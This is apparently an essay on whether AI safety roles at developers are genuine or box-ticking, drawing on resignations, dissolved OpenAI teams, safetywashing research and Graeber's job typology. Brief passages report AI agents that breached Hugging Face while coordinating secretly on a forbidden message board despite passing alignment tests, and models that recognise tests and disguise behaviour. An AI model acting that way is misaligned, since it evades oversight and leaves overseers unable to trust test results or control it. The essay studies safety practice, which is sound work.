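In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd found that ethics owners had to fit their work to three assumptions common in Silicon Valley: that talented insiders are qualified to settle ethical questions themselves, that a technical tool or procedure can fix most problems, and that the market sets the limits of what a company can do. Someone in this position can have real influence over a checklist but no say in whether the product should exist.

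*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova et al., 2021) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners at 19 organisations about current practice, emerging changes and what they hoped for. Most often, companies acted after bad publicity or outside pressure. Individuals often did the ethical work on top of their official jobs, and it counted for little in their employers' performance measures. This is almost the opposite of box-ticking, because these people did the work without holding a post that the company could point to.

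The study closest to the subject is *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) by Sanna Ali and colleagues, who interviewed 25 technology workers. The workers described policies, practices and outcomes as disconnected from one another, and the researchers identified three obstacles. Product launches took priority over ethics. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and ethics is hard to measure. Companies also kept reorganising their teams, which broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on to do their work. Workers who raised a problem therefore took a personal risk, which was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds.

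All three studies relied on people who agreed to talk, and none checked a worker's account of a particular finding by following that finding through the company's records. They are better evidence of how such work gets blocked than of how often. Most of the people in them also describe a struggle to change products, unlike Eric, who had nothing left to struggle for.

### "Nothing", "overruled" and "not enough"

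A tester who is unhappy with her employer may have any of three complaints. She may think her work did nothing, for example because her report went into a folder and nobody who could act on it opened it. She may think her work was overruled, because an executive read and understood the report but launched the model anyway. Or she may think her work was not enough, because engineers fixed what she found but she still considers the model, or the whole industry, too dangerous.

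Only "my work did nothing" describes a box ticker. A tester who was overruled took part in a decision and lost, which also happens to influential people. But if executives overruled every warning she gave, her work would have had no effect either, so it matters whether she was overruled once or every time. Someone could say their work was not enough even if it changed every model the company makes.

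Some well-known departures from OpenAI fit the other two descriptions. Leike's 2024 complaint that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2025) was mainly about being overruled by the company's leaders. William Saunders, who worked on Leike's Superalignment team, said he resigned because he didn't want to end up working for "the Titanic of AI", according to Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*. His comparison is consistent with safety staff doing useful work that fails to prevent a disaster.

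### David Robinson and the launch reports

David Robinson oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Box-ticking would be easier to hide in his job than in most other jobs at a developer, because launch reports usually appear too late to affect the release. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in an October essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

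Robinson's main charge is that OpenAI, as it sprints from launch to launch, is "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one human error can't cause a disaster. He also wrote that he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping planes, reactors or the financial system safe. These are all complaints that OpenAI isn't doing enough, and in the passages that reporters quote, he never says that nobody used his reports.

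Two of his remarks come closer to box-ticking. Explaining why he left instead of fighting for change, he wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The remark doesn't show whether they were sprinting to finish reports, which would put his team in Betsy's position, or to fix what the tests had found, which would not.

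He also called the industry's measures of how well AI systems match human values "coarse". In a Chinese-language column on his essay, the technology outlet ifanr (2026) also reports his concern that models may already be clever enough to recognise a test and disguise their behaviour. If they do, readers could learn little about a model even from a report that describes every test accurately. This would be means–ends decoupling, and the report's writers might be the first to notice it.

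There is also evidence besides Robinson's own testimony that his work had an effect. He helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework, according to Reuters, and led the drafting of the version in force, according to ifanr. That framework changed how the company handled Astra, regardless of what happened to the 12 reports. His job as a whole was therefore not nominal, though someone hired only to write the reports might have had a different experience.

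OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also listed improvements to security, monitoring and work with outside evaluators. The August slowdown that Ruwitch (2026) covered in *OpenAI says it will slow its AI model development* supports part of this reply. But a company can pause when it sees danger and still leave its safety staff too rushed to plan, and OpenAI doesn't address that complaint in the statement Bot Mutiny quotes.

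In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026), Josh Marshall points out that Robinson is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, and that his team was the link between the people building the models and the interested public. Robinson would know what testers told his team and what OpenAI published, but it is less clear whether he knew what executives discussed before a launch. Marshall trusts him partly because he arrived in 2023 sceptical of both the industry's promises and its doomsayers, and came to take the catastrophic risks more seriously. But Marshall also suspects that anyone who works at a company for three years absorbs some of its assumptions.

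### Benton, Coxon and a colleague who stayed

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, the outside evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier developer to spend too little on safety, because falling behind is too damaging. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face breach partly through luck. He wants companies to report dangerous incidents and near misses, and to let outsiders check that they meet minimum standards.

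Benton doesn't say that Anthropic ignored his research or overruled him, so his post is another case of "not enough". He says that many of his former colleagues were terrified of the systems they were building. Most of Graeber's box tickers felt almost the opposite, either bored or ashamed. But a tester can be terrified of the outcome and still write reports that nobody reads, so fear doesn't show whether a particular person's findings informed a decision.

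Jacob Coxon's resignation on September 8 attracted more attention, though he is the least useful of the three as a witness about safety jobs. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员辞职* (2026), a Chinese report on his departure, he had spent the previous three years helping to build models, working on pretraining first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He said that neither company was behaving responsibly and that both were gambling with people's lives in a race towards AI that improves itself. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) adds that he also worried that people were underestimating what AI could do.

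Coxon thought many people at OpenAI hadn't really grasped the risk, whereas Anthropic understood it better but felt unable to leave the race. He wanted the leading American developers to agree on a pace for new capabilities and to stop for a time if necessary. His testimony is about what the companies do with their knowledge, and he saw the product side of both. He had no safety findings of his own for anyone to ignore, so none of the three descriptions fits his job. His work plainly had an effect, and he objected to that effect.

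The most telling reply came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had been Benton's manager. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger, speaking for himself, said Coxon was correct and Anthropic had no plan yet. According to Huxiu, he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

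Hubinger still worked at the company he was criticising, so resentment at having left can't explain what he said. His admission also concerns the purpose of his own department. If alignment research hasn't yet produced a plan, Anthropic's researchers can't support a claim that the company has solved the problem. If the company made that claim, their jobs would be useful for box-ticking, but Hubinger was denying it in public. The research's lack of success so far also doesn't mean that nobody uses it.

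### An engineer who left on good terms

An engineer who helped launch Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote *Reflections on OpenAI* after leaving the company without a quarrel. "Safety is actually more of a thing than you might guess", he told readers who knew OpenAI mainly through its critics. He saw many people working on safety systems, mostly for practical dangers such as abuse, self-harm, political manipulation and biological weapons. Fewer worked on the risk that AI would seek power or improve itself very rapidly. Most of the work was unpublished, and he thought OpenAI should publish more of it.

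His account is evidence against the idea that OpenAI's safety teams existed only for show, because a company gains little reputation from work it keeps private. But he wasn't on those teams, so he could see that his colleagues were busy, as a visitor to Betsy's care home could have seen her filling in forms. He doesn't describe a finding that changed a product.

The engineer and Robinson also describe the same pace but draw opposite conclusions from it. The engineer's team built Codex in seven weeks, working until 11 or midnight most nights, and he counts it among the highlights of his career. Robinson saw constant sprinting as the reason nobody had time for larger changes. Both can be right, since the speed that excites people launching a product makes work harder for those who have to judge whether it is ready. Their description of the pace is probably accurate, since they agree on it despite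 feeling so differently about it.

### Why witnesses may lean one way

Contented staff rarely write essays about their jobs, so public accounts can make a problem look much more common than it is. In 2024, while a handful of objectors were leaving OpenAI and speaking out, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that most employees seemed content and that jobs there were still highly sought after. Suppose a company has 300 safety staff, and 30 of them think nobody uses their work. If 10 of those 30 speak out, and 9 of the other 270 do, more than half of the public accounts describe a problem that affects a tenth of the staff.

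Selection can also hide pointless jobs. Graeber heard from many legal aides but only a few lawyers, two public relations people and no lobbyists. He refused to infer that lobbying was useful, because lobbyists might spend less time on Twitter or be more inclined to lie. People in nominal safety roles could stay silent too. Someone who thinks the company is endangering the world can write a powerful resignation letter, but admitting to two years spent on reports that nobody opened is embarrassing and may put off the next employer. So the absence of complaints about pointless work among the best-known departures is only weak evidence that no such jobs exist.

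Share ownership can influence testimony in either direction. After Robinson's essay appeared, one reader quoted by ifanr wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. Another replied that in America people without money don't dare to speak, and that having enough money to tell the truth doesn't make it false. Disclosure would help, but the figures need careful interpretation. Someone who criticises the company while still holding its shares is more credible because she is risking her own money, whereas someone who has sold risks less by speaking. An employee who would lose unvested shares by leaving has a reason to stay and think well of her work.

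Witnesses have other interests too. Benton recommends independent checking and was joining an organisation that exists to do it, although he may well have chosen the job because he believed in such checking. Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm and said the decision to speak was his alone. The Codex engineer thanked several executives by name, and he had a reason to be kind because he said the work might draw him back.

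Legal agreements can stop people from speaking publicly. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released most former staff from the promise. Ordinary confidentiality rules still cover the details that would identify a box ticker, such as what a test found and what an executive did next. This may be one reason public testimony is so often about culture.

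Current employees also have to worry about keeping their jobs, especially since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. Their praise should therefore count for somewhat less, and their criticism for more.

### Questions that draw out usable testimony

"Do you feel your work matters?" invites an answer about mood, and a loyal employee will say yes. It is better to ask about events that the person saw, without asking for the confidential contents of a test:

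- Who outside the safety team last used something you produced, and how do you know that they used it?
- When executives go against your advice, do they give a reason? How often has it happened, and how often have they followed the advice?
- In an ordinary month, how much of your time goes into finding problems, how much into getting them fixed, and how much into describing the work to other people?
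- How long were you in the job before you understood who read your reports?
- Would the people who do the same work as you give the same answers? Who would disagree?
- Do you hold shares, hope to return, or have an agreement that limits what you can say?

An interviewer should ask a former employee who is angry with the company to describe a time when it acted on her work, and a contented one to describe a time when it didn't. Either may find this hard, but someone who has followed what happened to her findings will usually have an example of both. If a tester says she never heard what became of her reports, the interviewer should next ask whoever was supposed to receive them, because it's possible that nobody read them or only that nobody told her.

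## Ask what would change if the role were removed

A tester may know exactly who read her report and still not know what the company would have done without it. The removal test is to ask what would be different if the role did not exist. Part of the answer is about models and decisions, such as which flaws would have stayed in a model and which launches would have come sooner. The rest is about how safe the developer would look to regulators, customers, investors and potential hires.

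Betsy's recreation forms are an easy case. Without them, the residents would have lost nothing, and she would have had more time for the piano. The home would have lost a binder it could show to anyone who asked whether it consulted residents. If removing a role would change little except appearances, the role is probably box-ticking. A role that changes the models may also improve the company's reputation, and that doesn't count against it.

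The answer depends on whether the engineers or an outside evaluator would take over the work, or nobody would. If the engineers would run the same test just as well, the separate post adds little, even though the test matters. A job-seeker can also ask a narrower question, whether she would do the job better than the next applicant, since even an essential job can be easy to fill.

Roles are often removed briefly, as when a tester goes on leave, a post stands empty for three months, or an overloaded team skips a minor release. A candidate can ask what had to wait, who filled in, and whether anyone outside the team noticed. If every launch went ahead as planned and only the staff who write the system card complained, the post may exist mainly for the card. A gap of a few months is too short to judge research that takes years.

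### Three teams that OpenAI dissolved

OpenAI has carried out larger removals. It dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams in 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in early 2026.

When Superalignment's leaders, Sutskever and Leike, left in May 2024, OpenAI moved the remaining staff to other research groups, so the team it had promised a fifth of its computing power no longer existed. John Schulman, who led alignment work at OpenAI, left for Anthropic that August, and the safety lead Lilian Weng left in November, according to Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism. Some of Superalignment's research continued to appear after the team was dissolved. In June 2024 OpenAI published a method for finding interpretable patterns inside GPT-4, in a paper co-written by Sutskever and Leike.

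This removal gives little information about the models, because the team was preparing for systems that didn't exist yet. Even excellent work might have made no difference to anything OpenAI released in 2024. The company's image suffered immediately, because Leike publicly criticised its priorities as he left. An outsider who applies the removal test soon after a team closes will therefore see the change in appearances first, and may wrongly conclude that the team provided nothing else.

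OpenAI's AGI Readiness team mainly advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024. According to his farewell message, which Obsolete reproduces, the economic research group, until recently part of his team, moved under the new chief economist. The other staff joined various teams, and some projects went to Mission Alignment. Brundage said he had already told executives and the board a fair amount about the gaps he saw. They could still use or ignore that advice after the team was gone.

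Obsolete applies a version of the removal test to safety-minded staff in general. Driving such staff away does little harm if OpenAI's leaders would never change their minds about safety, because the staff made no difference anyway, but it might do great harm if the leaders could be persuaded. Brundage seems to have believed the leaders could be persuaded. He told colleagues that OpenAI needed employees who cared about the mission and that the precedents set by each launch mattered a lot, though he also had reason to be gracious, since the company had offered to support his next work.

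Mission Alignment, which inherited some of his projects, lasted about 16 months. Its job was to promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, would become "chief futurist". In *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, Panda (2026) reports that Achiam described his new role as serving the same mission. OpenAI could therefore keep claiming to promote that mission with one person in the new role instead of a team.

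Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, described the futurist post as nominal and wrote that Achiam no longer had the right to review products before launch. It also reported OpenAI's position that the team's former members were still doing similar alignment work. If Achiam did lose that right, applying the removal test would require examples of launches he changed while he had it, and Yicai gives none.

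The futurist post is also hard to judge by its effect on OpenAI's products. According to the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, Achiam called the post novel and experimental, and its purpose was to study how AI would reshape society and help institutions prepare. Its main effects, if it had any, would be in those institutions. Achiam announced his departure in July, after less than five months in the post. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had joined to lead a team called Strategic Futures, with a short handover from Achiam, so even in this case the role may have been only partly removed.

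None of the three cases isolates the effect of removing a role. OpenAI's staff grew from about 770 to 1,700 in the year before Brundage left, so many other things about the company were changing too. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the July 2026 move of safety staff into the research division was the second such merger in less than two years. The head of ethics and a former leader of safety teams also left that summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The Hugging Face breach came five months after Mission Alignment ended, but the warnings that OpenAI missed went to other staff, so the team's end may not have caused the breach.

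OpenAI also chose which teams to dissolve. If it picked the ones with the least influence, the effects of removing them would understate what its other safety teams contribute. If it picked the ones that caused the most trouble for product launches, the effects would overstate it.

The disputed break-up of the preparedness team shows that a team's work can outlast the team. Even if the team had gone by the time OpenAI slowed Astra, as TNW reported, the tests and the written rule still worked, and people in the company still had authority to apply them. If nothing seems to change after a team closes, that may be because the team had already turned its judgement into a rule.

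### The argument that safety work mainly improves appearances

The removal test could show that a role does harm. Graeber says that box-ticking undermines its own purpose by taking time and resources away from that purpose, as Betsy's forms did. Remmelt Ellen makes a related argument about AI safety research in a 2024 Effective Altruism Forum post, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*. Ellen argues that the research does its main damage outside the company, because people who think a developer is being careful are less likely to restrain it.

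His argument has four premises:

- Researchers can't make very general AI systems safe as fast as developers make them larger and connect them to more things.
- Visible safety work helps developers recruit idealistic staff, lobby politicians and attract customers.
- Developers depend on customers, investors, employees and regulators, who will restrict them only if they seem unsafe.
- Restricting what developers build and how people use it would reduce harm more than trying to make the systems safe afterwards.

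Ellen concludes that safety research inside these companies raises perceived safety more than actual safety, and so closes off better ways to reduce risk. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who raised the strongest objections in the discussion, summarised the argument in similar terms, and Ellen accepted the summary.

That comparison isn't quite enough to show harm. Let a be the risk that the work removes directly, b the amount by which it makes the company look safer, and k the extra risk that each unit of that appearance causes by weakening outside restraint. The total change in risk is then

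k × b − a

and the work does harm when this is positive. Suppose a = 2 and b = 10. The work improves appearances much more than safety, but if k = 0.1 it adds only 1 unit of risk and removes 2, so it still helps. If k = 0.3, it adds 3 and does harm. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured k for an AI developer.

Cotton-Barratt thought Ellen had set *a* too low, because imperfect methods might keep AI systems under control long enough to get important safety research out of them, even if the same methods would fail on much stronger systems. He also expected developers to take warning signs more seriously if worried researchers worked among them. OpenAI's results with Astra lend some support to his view, since the model refused far more forbidden hacking requests than its predecessor. But it didn't refuse all of them, which is consistent with Ellen's doubts about making such a general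 system safe in every use.

Cotton-Barratt also questioned b. He doubted that investors or regulators could tell a strong safety team from a weak one. If they notice only that a team exists, the company gets most of the reputational benefit when it sets the team up, and a better researcher mainly improves actual safety. Ellen's argument would then count more against having the team than against a capable person joining it. Ellen called the point fair and said he would think about it.

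Some safety work can make a company look less safe. Cotton-Barratt suggested that good monitoring of dangerous capabilities might alarm outsiders in time for them to respond. Ellen replied that it could be good marketing, because a company that needs a monitoring team must have very powerful products. The Astra announcement both warned the public about a dangerous model and advertised how capable the model was. But it also came with new restrictions on the company's own work, which advertising didn't require.

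If Ellen is right about the overall balance, developers should spend less on safety, and Cotton-Barratt wanted a much more robust argument before accepting that. Ellen's position is somewhat narrower, since he would welcome staff who limited an AI system to particular uses and users, as engineers do with other machines. He would prefer that developers openly admit they are being reckless and not hire for "close-to-ceremonial roles".

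Derek Shiller, another commenter, defended taking even a ceremonial role in some circumstances. The person in it could learn what the company was doing, influence colleagues over lunch, leave a written record of concerns, and be in place if the leadership changed its mind. She could also expose reckless conduct, and Ellen called this the crux for him. He had some hope that the presence of safety staff did more good than harm if they were willing to reveal malpractice.

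Since then several safety employees have criticised their companies in public even though it harmed them personally, which supports Shiller. But most described weak priorities or a bad culture, whereas Ellen wanted specific evidence that regulators and courts could use, such as proof of inadequate testing. Someone who relies on Shiller's defence and stays in an empty role so that she can give a warning later should decide in advance what would make her give it. Otherwise she could wait indefinitely while her name supports the company's claim.

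### Work that is genuine although nobody uses it

A role can look removable because nothing has happened yet. This is common in safety, where success often means that an accident doesn't occur. A team that does useful safety work and one that exists only to show compliance can therefore give the same explanation for their lack of visible results.

A test that finds nothing can still be informative. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model has a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw. If a test detects such flaws 80 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2 per cent. If it detects them only 20 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 8 per cent, and a useless test leaves it at 10. The sign of a genuine test is that somebody has shown it can fail a model, for example by running it on a model in which staff have planted a flaw.

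OpenAI found a gap of this kind in 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff limited access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had not caught, so earlier clean results had given no assurance about those failures, although they may have been informative about others. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures before restoring limited access, which is good evidence that it was using its testers' work.

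Some safeguards work by deterrence. A thief who learns that a company monitors every copy of its model weights may never try to steal one, so the log of blocked thefts stays empty. A broken alarm would also leave the log empty. To find out whether the safeguard works, the company can pay outsiders to attempt a theft without warning the staff on duty. A genuine safeguard stops or detects a good share of these attempts, and the team can name repairs it made after the ones that succeeded.

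Other staff are on standby, such as a team that could cut off a model at night. Drills are a better measure of their work than how often they act, which would make a quiet year look like a waste of money. Somebody should be able to say when the last drill was, how many minutes the team needed, and whether the people on duty could stop the model without finding an executive first. If nobody has held a drill, or if every drill happens at a convenient time with a week's notice, the team might fail when the company needs it.

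Research is the hardest kind to judge because its use may come years later or at another company. Schulman took what he knew about alignment from OpenAI to Anthropic, and a removal test confined to OpenAI would miss anything he achieved at Anthropic. Publication makes it much more likely that research will be useful later or elsewhere. Brundage left OpenAI partly because its limits on what he could publish had become too much for him, and research that a company neither uses nor releases can help almost nobody. Published research shows signs of being useful when people outside the team have repeated it, built on it or found a mistake in it. A team doing secret research should be able to name the future model or decision that would call for it and a date by which to check, since nearly anything may be useful one day.

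### Work that is used but mainly improves the product

The opposite mistake is to assume that safety work must be valuable because the company uses it. Engineers may adopt a safety team's method immediately because it makes the model more pleasant or reliable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's comparisons of a model's answers to train it towards the ones they prefer, grew partly out of safety research. Developers use it to teach models to refuse harmful requests, and it also helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for. Ellen lists such commercial use among his reasons against safety research at developers.

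Safetywashing is presenting work as a contribution to safety when it mainly serves reputation or product performance. In *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues looked for conditions that make it easy. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. The researchers statistically combined dozens of models' scores on ordinary benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge and reasoning, into one capability score per model. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score.

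Many safety tests ranked models in much the same order as tests of general capability did. The correlation was strong for some well-known tests of moral judgement and truthfulness, so a developer could expect to improve those scores just by training a more capable model. It was weaker for some tests of bias and of resistance to attacks on a model's safeguards. For knowledge useful in building weapons, the correlation was negative, with more capable models posing more danger.

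A model's score on a safety benchmark can rise even without a safety team's work. Suppose a developer's last model scored 60 on a truthfulness benchmark and its new one scores 82. The safety team might report a gain of 22 points. But if the new model's general capability predicts a score of 80, the team's work accounts for perhaps 2 of those points, and the model would have gained the other 20 without it. A candidate could ask the team for that predicted score, or for a comparison of two copies of the same model, one trained with the team's method and one without.

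A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate strongly with capability. A model that gives fewer false medical answers may hurt fewer people, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues' method is better at showing who deserves credit for a higher score than at showing whether the world is safer. Their results also come from models released by 2024, and a test that tracked capability then might not now.

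OpenAI's long-running model is a later example of capability and safety diverging. According to OpenAI, the persistence that helps such models solve hard problems also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A team that made the model more persistent would have improved the product but also increased this risk, even if the model's truthfulness scores had risen too.

A job's label doesn't settle which kind of work it involves. In 2023 Ellen complained to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that the AI safety section of its job board included product management, IT support and software engineering jobs at AI developers. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied in a forum discussion that even non-safety jobs at these companies could be the best step for some readers. The organisation still removed two of the jobs Ellen had questioned, one of them because it looked more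 focused on capabilities than it had in the original advertisement.

Whether anyone uses the work and whether the work lowers risk are therefore separate questions, and a role can fall into any of four positions:

| | The work lowers risk | The work does not lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody uses the output | A test result leads executives to restrict a dangerous model | A training method makes the product more pleasant, and the company reports the change as a safety gain |
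| Nobody has used the output | A response team passes its drills but has had no emergency, or a safeguard deters thieves | A team files reports that nobody reads, and the company cites the team as proof of its care |

Only the bottom-right position matches Graeber's box ticker. Alignment research may start there and move out of it years later, when another team builds on it, so a judgement about a research post needs a date for review.

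## Separate box-ticking from other failures and reach a verdict

A safety job can fail without being box-ticking. A tester may have too little time to find a flaw, or an executive may read her warning and launch the model anyway. From outside, these failures look much the same as box-ticking, because in each case the model ships with a flaw. But they need different remedies, and the wrong one wastes money. Hiring an assistant for Betsy, for example, would have produced more recreation forms, which her care home would still have ignored.

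The first four failures in the table come from Graeber. The overruled specialist and the under-resourced team fall outside his scheme because neither job is pointless.

| Failure | Telling sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Box ticker: supports a claim that the work doesn't make true | The developer cites the work in public, but nobody inside can name a decision it informed | Tie the findings to a decision, or drop the claim and the post |
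| Duct taper: repairs damage from a fault that shouldn't exist | The repairs work, but the same kind of damage keeps coming back | Fix the fault, and keep the repairs going until then |
| Flunky: makes a superior look important | The post grows with an executive's standing, whatever the amount of testing to do | Move the person to a team that needs the work |
| Flak catcher: receives complaints without power to act on them | Every complaint ends in an apology | Give the person some power, or send complaints to someone who has it |
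| Overruled specialist: gives advice that executives understand and reject | A dated refusal with a reason | Require written reasons, and allow an appeal to someone with no stake in the launch |
| Under-resourced team: does useful work on part of the problem | Its findings lead to changes, but it has a long list of things it couldn't test | More time, staff, computing power or access |

### Duct tapers, flunkies and flak catchers

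Graeber compares a duct taper to someone whose full-time job is to empty the bucket under a leaking roof because the homeowner can't be bothered to hire a roofer. He met a duct taper when the shelves in his university office collapsed. The carpenter never came back to fix them, and the buildings department employed a man whose entire job, as far as Graeber could tell, was to apologise for this. Graeber saw no reason why the university couldn't use the man's salary to hire another carpenter.

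Suppose the same trick keeps working on an AI model, and an employee spends every week writing filters against new versions of it because nobody will retrain the model. She is a duct taper. Unlike a box ticker, whose removal would change little except appearances, she stops real misuse, so removing her would do harm at once. Graeber also exempts work that closes the ordinary gap between a plan and its execution, such as a builder working out how to fit electrical sockets in a round room. A duct taper's job is pointless only if the failure was completely predictable and the organisation would rather pay for the damage than fix the cause.

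A box-ticking job can look like a duct-taping one. Graeber first describes Eric, the young administrator of the design firm's file-sharing system, as a duct taper, because the firm needed the system only to make up for partners who wouldn't talk to each other. He then reclassifies Eric as a box ticker, because the firm had put a novice in charge of the cheapest software it could find, and the repair had almost no chance of working. The same test applies to a safety team set up to fix a known fault. If the team lacks the tools and skills for the repair, it may mainly serve to let the company claim it is working on the problem.

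Flunkies are harder to separate from box tickers. A Dutch publisher employed a receptionist whose phone rang about once a day. Graeber thinks this was because visitors wouldn't take a company seriously with nobody at the front desk. A safety scientist could serve the same purpose if a chief executive took her to meetings with ministers mainly to look responsible. As long as she only adds to his standing, she is a flunky, as Chloe partly was. She becomes a box ticker as well if he tells the ministers that she checks every model when she doesn't.

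Graeber hesitates to call flak catchers pointless, because absorbing other people's anger is a real service to an employer. His example is Tim, a 19-year-old at the front desk of a college dormitory, whom residents shouted at about building work and unpaid rent. At an AI developer, the nearest equivalents may be staff who answer users' complaints or face hostile legislators. Policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were in that position at a New York City Council hearing on October 5, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that they couldn't put a number on the worst-case risk. That doesn't make them flak catchers, since nobody has a reliable number. Izaguirre (2026) reports in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that they stressed their focus on safety, a claim too vague to check. A more informative test would be whether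 they could take the council's questions to an executive and come back with an answer.

### What "duct tape" meant in New York

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, testified under subpoena at the same hearing, which the council held to consider 10 bills on AI. Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, quotes him as saying that the industry was unusually likely to think it had solved a problem when it had only applied "some duct tape that will fall off later". He had used nearly the same sentence before a Senate subcommittee five days earlier.

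Kokotajlo was talking about technical fixes, and he didn't say that safety staff had pointless jobs. He argued that developers train AI systems instead of designing them, which makes the field "more like psychology than engineering". Staff may therefore stop a behaviour in tests without removing its cause. His example was the group of agents that broke into Hugging Face. He said they had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests and still coordinated in secret. He added in Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, that models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so their behaviour in tests will soon provide almost no evidence of how they will behave in new situations.

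Graeber's duct taper knows that the underlying problem remains and is usually angry about it. Kokotajlo fears that companies will wrongly believe they have fixed the problem. That is closer to Rae and Alexander's probative blindness, in which a safety activity gives people more confidence than it justifies. The remedy is a test that can expose a bad fix. One breach doesn't show how often fixes fail. A fix that works for a year and then fails doesn't make the person responsible for it a box ticker, because it reduced the risk for that year. It would be fairer to call the work box-ticking if a company kept citing its test scores after its own staff had shown them to be unreliable.

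David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's launch reports, described something closer to what Graeber calls duct taping. In his resignation essay, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, he wrote that OpenAI looks for problems and improves its guardrails in response, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI could reply with Graeber's own exception, since some faults in a model appear only when people use it. That reply works for faults nobody could have foreseen, but less well for the Hugging Face breach, because staff had seen agents using the forbidden message board in May.

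### Overruled, unheard or short of time

Months before that breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that the executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The executives gave a reason, which suggests that somebody read the warning and rejected it, so "overruled" describes the two employees better than the headline's "ignored".

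*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story, adds that the employees said no extra safeguards followed. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. A larger team wouldn't have helped these two, because the executives had chosen speed. The two needed to be able to appeal to someone who didn't have a launch date to meet. According to the same summary, OpenAI staff said that president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey made many of the everyday security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not deeply involved. An appeal might therefore have had to go to the directors on the safety committee.

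Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, got no answer to his proposal. He opposed Google's deal with the Pentagon and sent Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives. Turner told the council that the executives never finished evaluating the proposal and that Google signed the deal while they still had it. The fitting remedy here is a deadline that binds the company, so that nobody can sign until the reviewers have answered.

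The episode is weak evidence about Turner's own job. Turner says in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he wrote the proposal in his personal time, so what happened to it doesn't show whether Google used his research. He also expected readers to object that the Pentagon would have refused his terms even if Google had adopted them. That may be true, but then the proposal would have failed on its merits, after somebody had considered it.

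METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach was useful work done with too few resources. Kokotajlo complained to the senators that the visit was short and its scope was narrow. He compared the restrictions to inviting someone to Jurassic Park to investigate a worker's death but forbidding questions about the other dinosaur escapes.

You can tell a team like that from a box ticker by asking what it would do with twice the time and access. METR could have started with the June 27 alert. A box ticker whose reports nobody reads would probably write longer reports.

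A shortage of staff can also turn into box-ticking without anyone planning it. An overworked team finishes its reports too late to affect the launch, and the company cites them anyway. Checking for a shortage early is worthwhile because extra time is often easier to arrange than a change in who makes the decisions.

### Two invented roles

Both roles below are invented, and their numbers are illustrative. Role A does not describe Robinson, and it is a coincidence that he also oversaw 12 reports.

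| What a judge finds | Role A | Role B |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's claim | "Our safety team reviews every model before release" | "We test every model for dangerous hacking skills before release" |
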